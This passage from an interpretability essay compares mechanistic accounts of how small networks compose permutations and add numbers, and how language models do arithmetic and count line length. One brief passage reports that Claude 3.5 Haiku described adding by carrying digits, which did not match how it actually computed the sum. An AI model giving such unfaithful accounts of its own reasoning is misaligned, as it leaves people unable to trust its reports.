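This makes the network seem less foreign. Chughtai and colleagues thought the algorithm they described was overly complex for a person, and took that as evidence that the functions natural to networks are fundamentally different from those natural to humans. But a patient person with five cards might well proceed by elimination. Their conclusion about networks depended on the vocabulary they had used to describe this one.

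Stander and colleagues argued that the network doesn't multiply matrices, except for the sign. They found no evidence of the other matrices in the weights, and explained the logits by the number of cosets each candidate shares with the right answer. A candidate that sends three cards to the same places as the right answer shares three of these cosets with it, so counting shared cosets ranks the candidates in the same order as the trace does. The logits alone are therefore not enough to tell which method a network uses.

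They also compared the neurons' output lists. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar lists, with an average correlation of 81%. Neurons tied only to related subgroups, such as the one that fixes card 1 and the one that fixes card 2, had a correlation of about zero, even though they often used the same irrep. I think this damages the matrix account less than it seems to, because a 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries and different neurons could work on different ones.

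### Tests that both algorithms pass

Stander and colleagues put more weight on experiments in which they altered the networks. If a neuron detects whether two numbers cancel, then reversing the signs of both input lists should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because each neuron would then be active whenever the numbers fail to cancel. All three predictions held. With absolute values, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Stander and colleagues called this result very strange, and the matrix account doesn't predict it.

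Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no useful exact cosets, so the coset account must be wrong for these networks.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two input lists | 1% | 3.85% |
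| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles all the scores, because ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2 and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. This makes a network that is already right more confident.

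The experiments could have refuted the coset account and didn't, which is some evidence for it. But they give no reason to prefer it to the matrix account, which treats modular addition as a special case of the algorithm it proposes.

### Five arrows in four dimensions

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both teams had missed. Three evenly spaced arrows of equal length can point to the corners of a triangle in two dimensions, four can point to the corners of a tetrahedron in three, and five need four dimensions. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep move these five arrows exactly as the shuffles move the cards, so each arrow lands where one of the five was. Wu and colleagues use the name ρ-set for a set of vectors that an irrep ρ rearranges in this way.

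In their account, each neuron belongs to a pair of arrows, b and b′, and all the neurons for one ρ-set share another fixed vector, a. The score of a candidate z is

−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′],

where the sum covers all 25 pairs of arrows. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The two terms inside the ReLU are the neuron's numbers for x and y, and the factor in front, with its minus sign, is its number for z.

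The dot product of an arrow with the vector a measures how far the arrow points in a's direction. Suppose these values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five arrows. The neuron for arrows 1 and 5 then has the same numbers as in the coset example. Changing x or y moves the arrows, but this only changes which of the five values the neuron receives.

The formula becomes much simpler after a change of variables. Since x and y only rearrange the arrows, the sum still covers the same 25 pairs if each b stands for the arrow that x would move onto the old b, and each b′ for the arrow that y makes of the old b′. The score is then

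−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU[a · b − a · b′].

The inputs x and y now appear only outside the ReLU, in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what remains of the candidate z after undoing both inputs. For the right answer, this is the identity, so the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs.

Suppose each arrow has a dot product of 0.8 with itself and −0.2 with any other. The score is then 8 minus a penalty. If the remaining shuffle moves a card from a place with value −4 to a place with value 4, it adds 8 to the penalty, while moves to lower values add nothing. Any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one card to a higher value, so no wrong answer can score more than 6.

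| What remains of the candidate | Score from the trace | Score from the ρ-set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the right answer) | 4 | 8 |
| Cards 1 and 2 swapped | 2 | 6 |
| Cards 1 and 5 swapped | 2 | 0 |
| All five cards in reverse order | 0 | −4 |

Both methods pick the right answer, but they treat the two swaps differently. The trace counts only the cards in the right place, whereas the ρ-set score also depends on which cards are misplaced.

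### How the arrows explain the earlier findings

Wu and colleagues proved that an input list has this arrow pattern exactly when it uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Both earlier teams had therefore found a real property of the neurons, and neither property implies the other. The trace uses a single irrep but isn't constant on cosets, and a list that is constant on cosets can mix several irreps.

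The coset account doesn't explain why the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero. The values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would distinguish the cosets just as well, but adding 1 to each value introduces the trivial irrep, which the trained neurons don't contain.

The arrows also explain a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In 50 training runs, networks learned the standard irrep much more often than a second irrep that also has 4 × 4 matrices, although the researchers had expected to see the two about equally often. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs 100. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400 neurons, far more than the 128 available, and none of the 50 networks learned it. This explanation came after the results, but it uses a number that neither earlier account gave a reason to calculate.

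Knowing the right mathematics still mattered. Wu and colleagues used an analogy with the doubled phases in modular addition to guess how a neuron's output list depends on its input lists, then checked the guess against the weights.

### A guarantee as referee

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into verifiers, programs that compute a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Their verifier takes a label for each neuron, giving its irrep and its arrows, and builds an ideal network that follows the formula exactly. The ideal network has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to find it. The verifier then computes a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

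Researchers trained 100 networks on S5. One verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on all 14,400 input pairs. Another verifier, based on cosets, could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

The 45 successes are strong evidence for the arrows, since a wrong description is unlikely to produce a tight guarantee by luck. The guarantee is valid whether or not the labels are correct, so it doesn't matter that the researchers ran the labelling program several times for each network and kept the best result. But they didn't count the time this took, so the threefold saving applies only to someone who already has the explanation.

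The zeros are weaker evidence against cosets. Wu and colleagues wrote that verifier themselves, and it had to use worst-case assumptions about everything the coset account leaves open, such as which value a neuron takes on each coset. They concede that some of these may have been harsher than necessary. Someone who favours cosets could fill in the missing details and try again, but the most natural way to do so is to say that the values come from arrows.

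### The networks that fell short

Of the 100 networks, 55 did not get a guarantee of 95%, and most of those got no guarantee at all. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the formula in one of two ways.

In some networks, the vector a was not the same for all the neurons, so the change of variables fails. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In other networks, neurons were missing for some pairs of arrows. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, just as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral.

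The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7%, and the average for all 100 was 50.4%, so the 45 faulty networks must have had guarantees near zero. About ten networks that seemed to fit the description still fell short of 95%, presumably because their weights were too far from the ideal ones.

Practically all 100 networks answer every question correctly, and in all of them each neuron uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets. But in almost half of the networks, nobody knows how the neurons combine to give the right answer. A specialist who checked only these two properties of the neurons could easily have concluded that the networks were fully understood.

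The arrows do no better on other groups. The same faults appeared in 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

Wu and colleagues say they found the gaps in their understanding when they tried and failed to get good guarantees. Gross and colleagues learned less from their proofs about finding the largest of four numbers, which confirmed what they already knew. Fluency in representation theory led both earlier teams to true statements about the neurons, but Wu and colleagues' failed attempts suggest that the teams couldn't use it to tell whether those statements were enough to explain the network's answers.

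### Would training find irreps without a reader?

Even if mathematicians find irreps because they look for them, a trained neuron's use of only one irrep of S5 still needs explaining. Any list of 120 numbers is a sum of contributions from the irreps of S5, just as any list of numbers is a sum of waves, but that sum can include several irreps.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that a simplified form of training leads to this result for any finite group. If the weights start at random, with probability 1 each neuron ends up with a single nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep.

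The theorem also describes the weights within that irrep. Each of a neuron's three lists corresponds to a matrix of coefficients, and training reduces each matrix to rank one, so one column and one row determine all its entries. The matrix for the output list becomes proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had already observed both patterns in their S5 networks, where the column and the row come from *a* and one of the arrows.

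The proof assigns each neuron an energy that measures how well its three lists fit together, and training always increases this energy. A neuron that mixes several irreps can be in balance only at a saddle point, where some small push would move it away. He and colleagues show that training from a random start has zero probability of leading to such a point.

The theorem is good evidence that irreps are more than the reader's habitual way of describing the network. A group's multiplication table determines its irreps, and nothing in the training refers to them. But the theorem applies to a simpler setting than the one in dispute.

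| | The theorem | The S5 networks |
|---|---|---|
| What a neuron does to its total | Squares it | Applies a ReLU |
| Training data | Every pair | 40% of the pairs |
| Size of the weights | Fixed while the irreps emerge | Free, with a penalty on large weights |
| Loss | An approximation for scores near zero | The usual loss |
| Training steps | Infinitely small | Small but finite |

The approximate loss matters most. He and colleagues prove that training on it stays close to training on the real loss for any fixed length of time, provided the scores are small enough. But the theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, so it doesn't strictly show that a network trained on the real loss ends up with one irrep per neuron.

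A network whose neurons each use one irrep could still give wrong answers. The proof of perfect accuracy by He and colleagues covers only very wide networks, and only groups in which the order of operations doesn't matter and no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. S5 meets neither group condition. For other groups they rely on experiments, including one in which the network reached 100% accuracy on a group of 21 elements. They also leave open why networks trained on only some of the pairs go on to answer the rest.

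The theorem also leaves open whether cosets are part of the network's mechanism. It allows a neuron's row and column to point in any direction, whereas cosets require directions from a small, finite set. In the commutative groups that He and colleagues analyse fully, the corresponding phases spread evenly around the circle. The evidence for cosets and arrows in S5 is therefore still experimental.

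The experiments also differ in which irreps the networks learn most often. When He and colleagues trained wide networks on shuffles of four objects, more neurons learned the irreps with larger matrices, which start with a larger share of the random weights. In the S5 networks, the 4 × 4 standard irrep was the most common after the sign irrep, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. The ReLU, the penalty on large weights or the limited number of neurons might explain the difference, but the theorem covers none of them.

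## Whether precision, generality and intuitiveness come apart in practice

The five arrows gave much better guarantees for the permutation networks than the cosets did, but elimination is far easier to explain to someone holding five cards. If every network were like this, researchers would always have to choose which standard they care about most. There is an old argument that they must, because no description of a complicated system can be best in every respect.

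### Choosing a scale of precision

In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), Vaintrob explains the saying, quoted by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that one can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. At a very coarse scale, someone could explain an 80-billion-parameter language model by counting how often each word follows the two or three before it. These statistics account for almost all of the fall in loss between an untrained network and the finished model, but they predict text worse than OpenAI's first GPT model.

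The percentage is misleading because loss is logarithmic. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Suppose the counts reduce it to 4 and the full model to 2. The counts then account for 77% of the improvement, but they leave as much uncertainty as a choice among 55 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for the full model.

An explanation at the finest scale would have to cover every accidental detail left by training. Even a perfectly trained ReLU network can't produce an exact cosine, because its outputs consist of straight pieces. An explanation limited to whatever improves the network's performance would still have to cover memorisation. Vaintrob points out that networks can use their spare capacity to memorise single training examples, each of which improves the loss a little. Counting only improvements on unseen text wouldn't exclude all memorisation either. A line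 from obscure fan fiction may appear online a few dozen times and end up in both the training text and the test text, so a mechanism that memorises it would count as general.

Vaintrob suggests setting the scale by comparing a model with a much better one. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and a far more capable successor reaches 1.8, the gap of 0.2 is the first model's natural scale. Researchers could then make the first model worse by about that much and check which of their findings still hold. Vaintrob would do this with a random search near the trained weights, which should remove mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify but barely improve the loss, such as memorised quotations. This gives up some precision to find what is general. The proposal still needs testing, and Vaintrob isn't sure that loss is the best measure.

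The biologist Richard Levins made a similar argument in 1966 about models of animal and plant populations. A model with every relevant detail would have too many quantities to measure and equations too hard to solve. Even if someone solved them, the solution would be too long to mean anything to a reader. Levins concluded that biologists can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. Some fisheries scientists gave up generality to make accurate forecasts for particular stocks, while Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only whether something would rise or fall. His point about unreadable solutions also concerns intuitiveness, because it depends on what a reader can understand, although he didn't include intuitiveness among his three standards.

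In 1993 the evolutionary biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this trade-off isn't logically necessary, since adding a term to a model can make it both more general and more realistic. The arrows partly support this objection. They describe the permutation networks more precisely than matrices or cosets do, and also explain what both earlier accounts got right. But they are less intuitive, because few people can picture five arrows in four dimensions.

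### The small networks compared

The table compares eight descriptions of the small networks. The ratings are rough, and the last column is for a reader without special training.

| Description | Precision | Generality | Intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition:** clock | Medium: fits the scores but leaves out how neurons multiply | Medium: needs numbers arranged in circles | High: like adding hours |
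| **Addition:** pizza | High for networks with fixed attention | Low: needs circles and fixed attention | Medium: slices of a disc |
| **Addition:** integral | High: explains the doubled angle and limits its error | Medium: clear in about half of 151 networks | Low: needs calculus |
| **Addition:** approximate remainders | Low: leaves out the steps in the weights | High: holds for one to four layers and many moduli | Medium: narrows down the answer |
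| **Addition:** torus to circle | Low: gives shapes but no sizes of errors | High: covers several designs and depths | Low: needs topology |
| **Permutations:** matrix products | Low: fits the scores but not the neurons | High: applies in principle to any finite group | Low: needs representation theory |
| **Permutations:** cosets | Medium: fits the neurons but gives no guarantee | Medium: fails for addition modulo a prime | High: works by elimination |
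| **Permutations:** arrows (ρ-sets) | High: guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks | Medium: fits about half the networks for five objects | Low: needs four dimensions |

No description rates high on all three standards. Precision and generality conflict most clearly, since the three most general descriptions are also the three least precise. Intuitiveness is less predictable. For example, the coset account is both easier to follow and more precise than the matrix account.

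### How language models add

Language models are a harder test because they learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Nikankin and colleagues examined two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They identified the parts that matter by replacing one part's activations with those from a different problem and measuring how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of those layers are enough to do this. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation.

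The rules the researchers assigned to neurons also predicted which neurons a particular problem depends on. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the smaller Llama model, the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score by less. The researchers had first thought the model might fail on problems that too few rules covered.

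Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers. They fitted GPT-J's activations for the first number in a sum with a line and four circles, which takes nine coordinates. They then inserted the fitted activations into a run with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the original sum's answer rose.

| What they inserted | Rise in the logit | Share of the full effect |
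|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix (line and circles) | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix kept more of the effect than the nine directions that hold the most variation, so the share of variation that a description explains is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Similarly, a straight line fits GPT-J's representation of the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but this still leaves typical errors of about 1.6, enough to confuse neighbouring answers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

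The circles also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose each candidate's score is a sum of cosines, as in the modulus-7 example, from circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A candidate that is off by 1 then scores 2.88 below the right answer. One that is off by 10 scores only 0.19 below it, because the two sit at the same place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly 10.

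Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They should have been more common if the cause was a forgotten carry, which is probably what someone who thinks in columns and carries would blame. The less familiar vocabulary gave the better prediction in this case.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports a third case, from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another finds its last digit. A review of the paper describes a feature that is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had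 found the answer, it described adding the columns and carrying the one, which is the most intuitive explanation but not a faithful account of how the model computed the sum.

### One mechanism or three?

The three accounts seem to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues say that an earlier finding, that models use waves to add, is only a partial view. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single algorithm, but their evidence was weaker for Llama than for GPT-J and Pythia, and they thought Llama might also use other methods.

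*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to connect the accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model relies on heavily for addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons follows a pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output points along the circle with the same period. For instance, when the model works with times of day, one neuron combines a signal that is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with another that is strong when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. In Nikankin and colleagues' vocabulary, this neuron is a heuristic with a simple rule, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it is one of several arrows on the circle of period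 5 that add up to an arrow pointing to the answer. Both descriptions of this neuron are correct, but only the second explains how its output combines with its neighbours'.

Feucht and colleagues may also have found part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Adding angles requires products, and Llama's neurons, unlike ReLUs, multiply two signals directly. In the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each input, as such a product requires. But in ordinary addition, both signals in every neuron depend on both inputs, so the evidence there is less clear.

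The paths in Claude plausibly fit the same scheme, though nobody has run the same tests on Claude. A circle of period 10 would represent the last digit, and a line or a circle of period 100 would represent the rough size.

Levins argued that if several simplified models with different assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. The studies of addition overlap in this way, but they aren't fully independent. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire of work by Feucht and colleagues, acknowledges that the team wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier research on waves in number representations. It also notes that using many circles for one number looks alien but is a common mathematical technique. Nikankin and colleagues provide more independent evidence, because they sorted neurons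 by everyday patterns and still found rules about remainders.

The two accounts still differ in how many neurons they cover. Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 for each operation, compared with the 28 in layer 18. Part of the gap may come from later layers that turn a finished sum into an answer, which in GPT-J contain most of the neurons that affect the answer directly. The heuristics account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division. The helix works well for subtraction, but it did worse than the nine directions with the most variation when GPT-J had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5. So the circles are more precise for addition, but the heuristics account is more general.

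In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark to test whether a shape belongs to the concept that researchers name it after. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. A circle that seems to represent the answer's last digit may therefore be a by-product of how the model represents 21.

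To find out, they removed related concepts from the activations and measured whether the evidence for the shape grew. It grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases, where a case is one concept in one layer of one model under one way of preparing the data. They count the other 81% as inherited from related concepts. Some of this inheritance comes from arithmetic rather than the models, since the last digit of a product is determined by the last digits of the numbers multiplied.

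Kumar and colleagues also found that the best-fitting shape was usually a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number. The ribbon is more precise than the helix but harder to picture. Even the better shapes capture only part of what affects accuracy. Removing the directions that a shape occupies lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while removing all the directions that carry information about the concept lowered it by 12.6. For addition in Llama, the drops were 2.0 and 6.3 points.

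For addition, the evidence favours one broad mechanism that researchers describe in several vocabularies, though its details differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this split. It reports that waves in number representations are universal across models, but that a geometry simple enough for a linear classifier to use appears only with certain choices of training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser.

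### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have lines of a fixed width, and a language model continuing one has to predict where each line will end. The model receives only tokens of different lengths, not an image of the page. If a line has room for 80 characters and 74 are already used, an eight-letter word won't fit.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the room left on a line of text. The model adds up the token lengths and represents the running count as a position on a curve in a space of only a few dimensions. Attention heads then twist the curve so that comparing it with the line's width gives the estimate.

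Splitting the activations into features gives a more intuitive description of the same count, as a family of features that are each active over a limited range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular spot. A label such as "about 45 characters into the line" is easy to read and reasonably accurate. But someone with only a list of such labels wouldn't know that the features lie along a curve, so they couldn't make sense of an operation that twists it. These features relate to the curve much as arithmetic heuristics relate to circles.

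As two counts on the curve move apart, the similarity between their representations falls, rises and falls again, although one would expect it to fall steadily.

In signal processing, this is called ringing. It happens when a sharp peak is built from too few waves, and it also causes the faint echoes around sharp edges in heavily compressed photographs. In a simplified example, 120 counts form a loop, and each count has a position on three circles. The loop goes round the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. Each position takes two coordinates, so each count has six. The similarity between two counts is then the average of three cosines, one for each circle.

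| Distance between the counts | 0 | 10 | 25 | 42 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.46 | −0.44 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

Counts that are 42 characters apart have a higher similarity than counts 25 or 60 apart only because six coordinates can't hold 120 separate directions. With more coordinates, the central peak and the ripples would both become narrower.

A reader who had never heard of ringing could have measured the curve accurately but would probably have misinterpreted the ripples. They might have looked for a reason why the model links counts about 40 characters apart, and perhaps invented a feature for it, or they might have dismissed the ripples as noise left over from training. The ripples are a side effect of fitting many counts into a small space. Here a technical concept makes the explanation both more precise and simpler, because the ripples no longer need a separate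 mechanism.

It is less clear how far the account generalises. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models and four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found such curves when a model could work out the quantity from the tokens themselves. When it had to combine information from several positions or draw on the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The strength of the twisting also varied, and was 4 to 10 times greater in Qwen3-4B. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares position features with automatically written labels and uses the mismatches to show where such labels fail.

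### Where the standards agree

The conflict between precision, generality and intuitiveness is easy to exaggerate, because researchers write more about cases where a familiar description fails. Two of the 28 addition neurons in Llama have a description that meets all three standards fairly well. One is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity. A child can understand "odd or even", and it is exactly what a wave with period 2 represents. The description is also fairly general, because the same neurons work in the same way for months, weekdays and hours.

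This agreement probably arises because Llama was trained on text by people who write numbers in base ten. Its circles have periods such as 2, 10 and 100, so someone who knows about even numbers and last digits already has most of the concepts they need. The networks trained on addition modulo 113 instead use frequencies such as 14 and 35, which have no everyday names.

The months are another case, and here expert knowledge could mislead. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. This is much easier to explain than a rotation. But Llama represents the names of the months in a circle, so a reader who knows how small networks add modulo a prime would naturally guess that it moves halfway round that circle.

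They tested it by copying the relevant part of the activations from one kind of problem to another. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and this kind of transfer worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right. Copying from questions about months into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never made the model name a month.

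The simple description also explains some of Llama's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong answer to a question about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which in this example means turning 30 into June.

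The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the answer by moving the sum along them, which is why Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, so the intuitive, general and fairly precise description covers the addition but not the conversion that follows it.
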